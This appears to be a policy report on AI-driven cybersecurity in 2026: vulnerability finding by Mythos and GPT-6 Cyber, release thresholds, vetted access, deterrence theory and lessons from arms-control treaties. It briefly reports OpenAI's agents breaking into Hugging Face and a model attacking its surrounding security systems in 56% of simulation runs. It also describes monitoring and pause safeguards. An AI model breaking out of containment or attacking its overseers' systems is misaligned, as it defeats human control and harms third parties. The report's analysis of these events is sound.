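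Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 reached that level on the Chrome test in only about three months. Anyone who planned repairs around the forecast would have had less time than expected to prepare for that kind of attack.

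### What the "Critical" threshold changed

The threshold had a clearer effect on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that when OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, its framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Eleven days later, a significant number of the jobs it had paused for failing its new security requirements were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company moved safety research to the more secure systems first.

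If OpenAI's new monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company would be unlikely to accept these burdens just for publicity.

However, OpenAI's best-known pause that month had another cause. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says it did this after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It would probably have paused even if its framework had contained no thresholds. It then kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August while it set higher standards for safety and security.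 Both the break-in and the concern about Astra contributed to those standards.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The public version would come soon, but at first only a small group of testers would get its advanced cyber abilities. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Both models ran that simulation without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

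The threshold probably brought Astra tighter security, more monitoring and a delay of some weeks. It probably had less effect on the limits on cyber work, because OpenAI already restricted such work on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model rated only High. OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards might mistakenly interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

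GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, followed in November. OpenAI first offered it to selected members of Daybreak Red, its access tier for advanced security testing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that all approved Daybreak Red customers were due to get it over the following weeks. The previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was rated High and had also been available only through Daybreak Red. So the higher rating doesn't seem to have changed who would eventually get the model, though it may have slowed the rollout and led to stricter checks.

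### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they considered high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 400 of these in its own systems. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Some of that increase may have come from Mozilla searching harder the second time rather than from the better model.

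Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Human experts checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 1,587 were real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

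Anthropic gave some good reasons for the low number. Most reports were recent, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, so most of the delay came from the queue of flaws that people still had to check, report and repair.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's public records with its claims. By September, the total had risen to 26,153 findings, but more than nine-tenths still had not reached a maintainer, and the main record listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, which would still be less than a fifth of the flaws reported. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3%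 those ratings.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his counts. They show that d, the delay before a fix exists, was often longer than the five-month buffer. The buffer had achieved almost nothing for open-source flaws that nobody had reported by the end of August. The counts don't show that Project Glasswing failed, because they seem to cover the open-source projects and leave out most of what partners such as Mozilla fixed in their own products.

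Companies that could repair their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. This suggests that many repairs would have happened without privileged access to Mythos, and that open-source projects needed people to check and fix flaws more than another model to find them.

A thorough search doesn't remove every flaw either. After the work with Mythos, GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox. It also wrote exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, according to The Indian Express. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities*. The Vanguard USA relays a claim that the owners had patched everything,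 but The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and that other fixes were still in progress. The second account seems more likely because earlier fixes had arrived slowly.

### "Black October"

Between 16 and 23 October, so many serious flaws became public that some people called the month "Black October". The most widespread were two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose language outsiders can identify. These two flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on someone else's server and so steal data or alter a website.

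Defenders found the flaws first, partly because they had access to advanced AI. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's models and their own expertise to build working exploits in early August. Some of the underlying weaknesses had been known for years, but experts had thought them too complex to exploit. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently, so attackers with good tools might have found them too.

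The fixes didn't arrive until 21 October, about eleven weeks after Calif's exploits. Sundararajan, in *Black October*, reports that details leaked before then and that volunteers did much of the patching. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October. In Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, says his company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

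However, a flaw can be disclosed without anyone trying to exploit it, and an attempted attack can fail. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026), a review by the security company Hacktron, makes it possible to separate disclosed flaws, attempts and successful attacks for the five main incidents. It covers the evidence to the end of October.

| Incident | Fix | Evidence of attacks | Evidence that attackers used AI |
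|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | Attackers took over 24 firewalls; attempts were widespread | Signs of AI-assisted tools, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit |
| Flaw in Brotli, which compresses web data | 21 October | A US agency lists it as exploited; one recorded attack failed in all 50 laboratory repeats | None reported |
| Flaws in Plex, a home media server | Early August | Confirmed; attackers installed software that mines cryptocurrency | None reported |
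| Flaw in GitLab, used to develop software | 21 October | None reported, though attackers tried to use an earlier flaw | None reported |
| Weak keys at eMudhra, which vouches for websites' identity | Chrome blocked them on 17 October | None confirmed | None reported |

The attacks on the 24 firewalls were serious and are documented, and two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack when Wired reported on 24 October, but evidence of the firewall attacks emerged two days later. Thirty-two British government services went offline, but officials took most of them down as a precaution while they installed the fix, so the outages are not evidence of successful attacks.

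Attackers did use AI elsewhere that month. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* relays a Reuters report that one criminal had AI agents break into more than 100 companies. It also relays a warning from Microsoft about ARTEX, a tool that automated attacks on hundreds of organisations. The newsletter doesn't name the models behind either campaign. OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions couldn't have stopped the attackers if they used downloaded models, though stronger safeguards might have if they tricked a closed model.

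Some people suspected that AI had helped hackers attack refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, but nobody had publicly confirmed this. Researchers at the security company Claroty then showed that AI could help them write exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6. This makes the suspicion plausible but doesn't show whether the hackers used AI.

The Center for AI Safety also cites Google research which found that AI had doubled the monthly number of disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) points out that successful attacks did not necessarily rise at the same rate. Disclosures would also rise if defenders were using an adaptation buffer well, since they must find flaws before fixing them.

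### How fast the fixes spread

Hacktron reports Wiz's finding that the number of vulnerable machines visible on the internet fell by about 67% in the first week after the PHP fix. At that pace, the number would have halved every four or five days, and almost no machines would have been exposed after five months. But nearly half of the affected organisations still had the flaw after a week. Attackers began using the Plex flaws more than two months after a fix was available, and they still found servers without it.

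Some owners didn't know they had anything to fix. The attacked firewalls ran PHP, but few people think of a firewall as a web server. A week after the PHP fix, the Dutch cybersecurity centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws and still investigating 354 of them. Alpine Linux, which makes an operating system, installed the new version of GitLab but remained vulnerable because its copy didn't include the component that contained the repair.

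Several executives concluded that patching could no longer keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said defenders would have to "completely switch the defense model". UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026) reports a similar warning from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, who expected there to be too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Both companies sell AI for security work, but the record of the open-source repairs gives their warning some independent support.

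If they are right, defenders should use more of a buffer for measures that work even when a flaw remains. Anthropic recommended some of these in May, including requiring a second proof of identity at login, securing default settings, and keeping detailed logs to help staff notice intruders. Bernardi and colleagues would add ways to limit the damage, such as spare systems and plans for rapid repair. A power company with a tested backup is safer whether the intruder uses a known flaw or an unknown one.

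Hacktron also tested which models could adapt a PHP2Shell exploit to a new target. Almost every target needs a different exploit, because servers arrange their memory differently. The most advanced models adapted one within hours, but none of the open models Hacktron tried succeeded. The open models' failure may help explain why confirmed break-ins were so much rarer than attempts. Skilled people can adapt an exploit without AI, though, and Hacktron expects open models to narrow the gap.

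### Does restriction disarm the defenders?

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 2026) that holding back models mainly hurts defenders. Attackers can download a model only a few months behind the best, remove its safeguards and train it further for hacking, so they have little reason to rely on a closed model whose developer watches them and may block them. Strict limits on closed models would then mostly affect honest users.

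Saxe also thinks that defenders would gain more than attackers if everyone had good AI. There are many more defenders, they have more computing power, and they control the software under attack and can check it before release. They are already losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. Skilled, well-funded attackers would gain less because they can already get into almost any organisation. He therefore wants advanced cyber abilities to be widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open models.

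Hugging Face's experience in July seems to support him. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle says Hugging Face defended itself against OpenAI's agents with open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones. But Rathle is an executive at Neo4j, not Hugging Face, and he is describing events before OpenAI expanded its access programme on 10 August. Even so, his account points to a weakness in vetting, because a company under attack can't wait for someone to approve its application.

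OpenAI's figures show that approved users may still be refused help. Its Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for ordinary defensive work, such as finding flaws, analysing malicious software and checking patches, and a Red tier for people who need to write exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of advanced cyber requests from the public and only 2.0% from Blue users. In a later test of remote attacks, Astra refused every task even with Blue access, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them. Many defenders don't need help with exploits or attacks, but those who need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous get little from Blue.

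The case for vetted access is that it can give defenders better tools than attackers, at least for a while. A bank with Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber can find some flaws before an attacker who has only open models. General release would also give the bank's model to any attacker who could get past the safeguards. Hacktron's test suggests that this difference still mattered in October. OpenAI checks the identity of Daybreak members, monitors their work and requires individual users to log in with physical security keys, which makes it harder for a criminal to use a defender's account.

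However, the programmes have been small. Anthropic had approved about 200 organisations by June and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Vetting 200 large companies helps protect the millions of people who use their products, but it does little for a hospital whose weakest point is an old server it set up itself.

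Saxe and the supporters of vetting disagree less than they seem to. Both want developers to monitor closed models and block abuse, but Saxe would admit most users first and remove abusers later. That seems reasonable for reviewing code or writing patches, where companies that could repair their own software made quick progress with public models. It is riskier for writing complete exploits against widely used software, because one undetected user could do great damage before the developer blocked him. Saxe also wrote before GLM-5.3 was published and before the October attacks, when he could still point out that no crisis had arrived.

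After those events, Lambert reconsidered his claim that the world would have coped if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He still expected existing trouble to accelerate, without a sudden disaster. He took reports that emergency cybersecurity teams were under strain as a sign that "the system" was working, since more people were joining the effort to repair software. But he admitted that some people who had warned about Mythos had described the coming instability reasonably.

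His original evidence was the quiet month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. By then, Mozilla, Cloudflare and others had spent almost five months fixing flaws that Mythos had found. An attacker with Mythos in April would have faced software without those repairs. The quiet month therefore can't show that an early leak would have been harmless, because the delay may have kept it quiet. It also doesn't prove that the delay worked, because maintainers had fixed so few of the open-source flaws by September that attackers' own limits may explain more of the calm than the repairs do.

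## Can a rule restrain those who intend to ignore it?

A rule against hacking won't stop a criminal who has already decided to break into a hospital's network. The same is true of every law, so if this counted against AI standards, it would count against all laws. Burglars ignore the law against burglary, but nobody proposes repealing it, because it deters people who might have become burglars and dealers who might have bought the stolen goods, and it lets the police arrest those who do break in.

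The objection could be that a standard has no effect, because the people it tries to restrain are those who would misuse AI, and they will carry on exactly as before. Whether this is right depends on whom the standard addresses.

### Rules for attackers and rules for suppliers

Laws against computer crime apply to attackers, who are numerous, often anonymous and often in another country. Safety frameworks, California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act apply to developers instead. Governments could write similar rules for cloud companies, which rent out computing power, and for websites that host downloadable models. These suppliers are far fewer than attackers, their identities are known, and they have customers, staff and money to lose.

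A rule can restrain someone who intends to ignore it if his supplier follows it. Suppose a thief wants GPT-6 Cyber to write an exploit. OpenAI does the vetting, so his disregard for it doesn't get him the model. This is denial, which means preventing an act by making it harder to carry out, whatever the penalty. He can still lie on an application, steal a customer's account or look for another supplier, but each takes effort and might expose him.

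Denial becomes unreliable as the number of suppliers grows, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't comply. If each of n suppliers independently complies with probability c, the chance that all of them do is

c^n

With c at 95%, that chance is 77% for five suppliers, 36% for twenty and less than 1% for a hundred. The formula overstates the risk in one way, because attackers don't always know which supplier is careless, and that supplier may have a worse model. It understates the risk in another, because once one supplier publishes its weights, attackers don't need any of the others. The non-compliance objection therefore gets stronger as a capability spreads. While only a few companies have the capability, their compliance matters much more than whether attackers respect the rules.

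The security researchers who complain that vetting burdens honest defenders have a fair point, but vetting can inconvenience a hospital's security team and still keep GPT-6 Cyber away from thieves.

### When breaking a rule pays

Suppliers need a reason to comply, and for some of them the reason will be fear of punishment. Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain. The standard account comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending their time and money in another way. If Y is the gain from the offence, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment expressed in money, the offender expects a utility of

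p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

U describes how much the offender values each amount of money. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the expression reduces to Y − p·f, so an offence pays only if

Y > p × f

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €50 billion, so the largest possible fine is €1.5 billion, and there is a 20% chance that the Commission discovers a breach and imposes the full amount. The expected fine for a breach is then €300 million. On average, the developer would gain by skipping a required safeguard to launch early if doing so earned it an extra €400 million, but would lose if it earned only €100 million.

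The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it did so and the company lost its extra profit as well as paying the fine, a breach would pay only if (1 − p) × Y were greater than p × f. To deter the company, p would have to be at least

Y / (Y + f)

| Extra profit from the breach | Chance of punishment needed, with a fine alone | With a fine and loss of the profit |
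|---|---|---|
| €100 million | 7% | 6% |
| €400 million | 27% | 21% |
| €1.5 billion | 100% | 50% |
| €6 billion | No chance is high enough | 80% |

The power to withdraw a model matters most when the gain is large, because a €1.5 billion fine cannot outweigh a €6 billion profit. The right-hand column is optimistic, though, because a company would keep whatever it had earned before the withdrawal order, and published weights would stay public.

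American penalties are much smaller.

| Rule | Start | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
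| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | None |

The company in the example takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Even if California were certain to fine it, a single fine of that size would not deter it from a breach worth €400 million. If the state laws restrain large developers, the main reason must be something other than the fine.

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* argues that firms may give up short-term gains from evasion if they care enough about their future dealings with the enforcer. A leading AI developer releases several models a year and deals with the same officials each time, so an official who catches it lying once can make every later release slower and more expensive.

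### Detection and severity

Becker's formula suggests that a government can deter equally well by doubling either the chance of conviction or the punishment, if offenders are indifferent to risk. People who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction, and people who dislike it respond more to the punishment. Catching offenders costs money, but a legislature can raise a fine at almost no cost. The cheapest way to deter offenders who are indifferent to risk is therefore to punish very few of them very harshly. The EU can't do this to AI developers because the Act caps the fine. Once the Commission imposes the maximum, it can strengthen deterrence only by catching more breaches or using its other powers.

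Research on crime also favours better detection. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013) reviewed studies of policing and punishment. Studies of changes in police presence consistently found a deterrent effect on crime, whereas lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest effect. In a later chapter with the same title, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

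In one of them, a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay. Another examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction can bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had narrowly avoided a second strike, but the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. A study in Richmond, Virginia, found no apparent effect from much longer sentences for gun crimes. The other two studied young people who reached adulthood and faced harsher courts. Neither found convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes, although young men in one of the studies did realise that their chance of going to jail for car theft had risen.

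These results may not fully apply to AI companies. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the research arm of the US Department of Justice, says that harsher punishments are ineffective partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. OpenAI has lawyers who know the penalties exactly, so it would probably respond more to the size of a fine than a car thief does to the length of a prison sentence.

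One of Nagin's explanations seems to fit companies better. Someone who is arrested can lose friends, family and social standing whatever sentence follows, and these losses may hurt more than the sentence. Similarly, an AI company under public investigation could lose customers and staff before any fine. But detection alone isn't enough. In the fine-collection trial, people paid because getting caught led to something they disliked.

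The 20% chance of a fine in the earlier example depends on three steps. Someone has to notice the breach, and the Commission has to prove it and then impose the fine. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 60% and two-thirds, the overall chance is 20%. Raising the chance of noticing to 90% would raise the overall chance to 36% and the expected cost to €540 million, enough to deter the breach worth €400 million. Noticing is probably the hardest step when a company fails to protect a model's weights, because customers can't see how well it guards its servers. Its employees can, and California's law protects those who report serious dangers. Outside evaluators with real access could also help detect breaches.

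Good detection would also help officials decide where to spend their time. Niskanen Center's *Certainty as a Foundation for Justice* argues that highly certain punishment separates would-be offenders who can be deterred from those who can't, so scarce resources can go to the most serious and persistent offenders. An AI regulator with a small staff needs most companies to comply without much supervision so it can concentrate on the few that won't.

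### People and organisations that threats don't reach

Deterrence works poorly against anonymous users. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on his own machine leaves no record with any developer, so his chance of being caught is close to zero unless the police can trace the attack itself, and raising the maximum sentence does little to change that.

States are also hard to deter in this way. No court can reliably fine or arrest a foreign intelligence service, and it may be willing to accept sanctions from other governments. Denying them the weights is more promising, since strong protection works even against a thief who doesn't fear punishment. But a single company doesn't yet seem able to achieve the strongest protection that RAND describes.

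A company that expects a decisive lead is perhaps the most worrying case, because it is the sort of supplier that rules can normally influence. If its directors think that building a far more capable AI system first would be worth €100 billion, a certain fine of €1.5 billion would take away only 1.5% of that gain. They may also expect to be so powerful by the time the case ends that nobody will dare to collect the fine. A government could restrain such a company only if it could stop the training run or block the release. A company near bankruptcy is a different problem, because nobody can collect a fine larger than what it owns.

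Fines don't deter AI models either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was no human attacker to deter. But a rule can give a developer a reason to contain its models and monitor them. The objection that criminals ignore rules is therefore weakest when the danger comes from the model, because the developer who must comply is also in a position to prevent the harm.

### Do promises bind, or do only the willing make them?

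Scholars of international law have debated a subtler version of the non-compliance objection. Countries usually keep their treaties, but they may mostly sign ones that require what they were going to do anyway, in which case the treaties do little to change their behavior.

A country can have a perfect record of compliance because it chose easy treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, answering researchers who had concluded from high compliance that treaties need little enforcement. They imagined a school board member who supports cuts to music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about as many mistakes in both districts and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras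 that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as the extent to which it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper treaties need more enforcement, and illustrate this with a model of two countries that both start with tariffs of 100%. In the model, as the agreed tariff cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each country can punish the other's cheating by raising its own tariffs again for a while. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting only two periods, but even the threat of raising tariffs forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5%, and matter less than the rising temptation to cheat.

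Downs and colleagues base their argument on historical cases. Countries agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the Uruguay Round of negotiations, and the new World Trade Organization made retaliation against cheats nearly automatic. Under the previous system, countries had used sanctions only once. Countries made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required those cuts. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements, including arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, had little provision for enforcement, though they doubt that these agreements were as deep as they looked. A few cases can't establish a general law, but they are enough to show that high compliance alone proves little.

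Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the problem statistically using Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under which countries promise not to restrict ordinary payments abroad. She had yearly data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of their observations, compared with 76% for non-signatories. An earlier analysis by Beth Simmons had found that signatories were up to 27% less likely to restrict payments, after allowing for measurable differences between countries.

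But much of the change came before countries signed, when the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over four years or so. Von Stein held other measurable factors constant and found no real difference between countries about to sign and countries that already had. The IMF encourages countries to sign once it thinks they are ready, so signatories may differ from the rest in ways that are hard to measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She compares this to judging a drug by letting the sick and the healthy choose whether to take it. Using a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured causes of signing, she concluded that the promise itself did little to constrain countries.

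Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection was a problem but rejected von Stein's conclusion. A treaty can attract willing countries and also hold them to their promise later, so evidence that it attracts them isn't evidence that it fails to constrain them. They also objected that her method relied on strong statistical assumptions, and they found that selection explained little of the difference between her results and Simmons's. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they again found that the treaty had a substantial effect, close to Simmons's original estimate.

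The size of the effect remains uncertain because two reasonable methods produced very different estimates from the same records. It is also unclear why restrictions fell before signing. Governments may have signed because they had already lifted their restrictions, or they may have lifted them in order to sign. In the second case, some of the change that von Stein attributes to selection would be an effect of the treaty.

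### Selection in voluntary AI commitments

The same uncertainty affects AI companies' promises. Suppose six of ten developers already test their models for dangerous abilities. Those six sign a promise to test, and all keep it. The other four don't sign and don't test. Compliance is perfect and signatories behave far better than non-signatories, but no developer has changed its behavior because of the promise.

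The dates of the real frameworks are mixed evidence on whether the promise companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the summit, so the promise can't explain why those three began. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the next summit, which was the agreed deadline. They might have written frameworks eventually, but the promise probably affected when they did. However, publishing a document takes little effort, and in the terms of Downs and colleagues it is a shallow commitment.

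Deeper commitments have a mixed record. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when keeping it began to look burdensome and nobody could punish the company for the change. OpenAI's pause of some work on Astra is better evidence that a framework can constrain the company that wrote it, though the Hugging Face break-in makes it hard to tell how much the framework contributed.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, had already criticised the frameworks for lacking real external accountability. They pointed out that food and medicine makers aren't the only judges of their products' safety, and wanted independent bodies to help set AI thresholds and check whether models had crossed them. That would address selection as well as enforcement, since a company would no longer choose how difficult its commitments were.

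The White House accord of 29 September 2026 remains voluntary. The Associated Press reported that technology companies had agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. If all six comply, that will be little evidence that the accord restrains them unless one of them does something costly that it wouldn't otherwise have done, such as delaying a profitable model after a bad audit.

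A law reduces the selection problem because a developer can't decline to sign it. A developer could stop doing business where the law applies, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed AI rules, and few companies could afford to avoid all three states as well as the EU. Selection can still occur in California, where a developer writes its own framework and can make it weak. The law mainly makes it harder for a company to publish a demanding framework and then quietly ignore it.

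### What a rule does after someone breaks it

A standard defines what counts as a breach. Once it exists, a company that releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards has failed to meet a specific requirement, rather than just made a decision that others may dislike, so people can respond without first arguing about what it should have done.

The European Commission can then demand documents from a developer and access to its model, and fine the company for refusing or giving misleading answers. A developer that hides a breach therefore risks punishment for the concealment even if the Commission can't prove the breach itself. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law will set a limit of 72 hours. Even when an incident results from someone else's crime,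 the report lets officials warn other companies that have the same weakness.

Courts can also use a standard to decide who should pay for harm. Normally, an injured person has to show that the harm wouldn't have happened "but for" what the defendant did. A developer might respond with the replacement argument, that the attacker would have used another model. That defense doesn't always succeed, as the example of the asbestos mines suggests. In a similar real case, *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers with cancer couldn't prove which employer's asbestos dust had caused it. Britain's House of Lords still held the employers liable, because each had wrongly exposed the workers and so increased their risk.

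Williams and colleagues think similar reasoning could apply when several AI models contribute to one harm, for example when someone uses them to make sexual images of a person without consent. They don't attempt a full legal analysis. AI cases would also raise difficulties that *Fairchild* didn't. A court might decide that a criminal's free choice to attack someone was the real cause, or that one model's contribution was too small to count.

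But the employers in *Fairchild* were liable only because they had failed in a duty to protect their workers. A standard helps establish what an AI developer's duty is. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the fines in California's law, so a victim can't sue under it. A victim suing on other grounds might still cite the company's published framework as evidence of what the company knew.

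People outside government can respond too. A hospital can write compliance into its contract with a developer, and an insurer can charge more for covering a company that has broken the rules. An engineer who objects to a release has a stronger case if she can name the requirement it violates. But a public finding that a rival broke the rules could also help OpenAI justify weaker safeguards under its competitor clause.

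All of this depends on someone outside the company learning about a breach. The European and Californian rules require developers to give officials at least some of the information needed to detect one. If an auditor under the White House accord reports only to the company's board, a signatory could break its promise and no one else would have the chance to respond.

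## What happened to earlier rules made after a dangerous technology existed?

Governments have often regulated a dangerous technology only after somebody had it. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons before the main treaty against their spread opened for signature in 1968. Armies had used poison gas on a huge scale before the 1925 ban, and programmers in many countries were sharing strong encryption while the United States was trying to stop its export. Heritable genome editing is a partial exception, because China had a rule against it years before anyone tried it, but the serious penalties came afterwards. These late rules had very different results, and the encryption controls did damage that outlasted them.

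### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President John F. Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that at worst a president in the 1970s might face 25. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Swedish peace institute's latest yearbook. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the original four.

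The difference between 25 and nine isn't a reliable measure of the treaty's effect, because Kennedy may have overestimated the danger. He was defending talks on a nuclear test ban, and his figures for 1970 and 1975 described what he feared could happen "unless we are successful".

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed five years later. It recognised the five countries that had already tested a bomb, including China, as nuclear powers. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. So although nuclear weapons already existed, the treaty came early enough to affect most of the countries that might have built them.

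India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, so they broke no promise under it by building weapons. Iraq had joined, and broke its promise by running a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, no other country left in the treaty's first 50 years, and none succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

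The record would look much the same if the countries that joined were simply the ones that didn't want nuclear weapons. The same selection problem made the IMF's treaty hard to judge. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around it in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year, then compared cases that looked very similar except that one country had joined and the other hadn't. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member had a 1.14% chance.

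Those yearly figures imply a large difference over time. If they stayed constant, the chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons at some point in ten years would be

1 − (1 − 0.0665)^10 ≈ 50%

for a non-member and about 11% for a member. Pursuing a weapon isn't the same as getting one, so the figures don't mean that half of all countries outside the treaty would have had the bomb within a decade.

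The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and those that try usually hide it, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result. Countries also hide their interest in the bomb, so the matched pairs may have differed in that interest, which matters most. CSIS still considers the matched-pair estimate the most credible statistical estimate so far, because a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the finding.

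Selection is a weaker explanation for why a government complies with a treaty it inherited. Such a government may want nuclear weapons and regret that its country joined. But if it expels the inspectors, it reveals its plans, and powerful countries may respond with sanctions or force.

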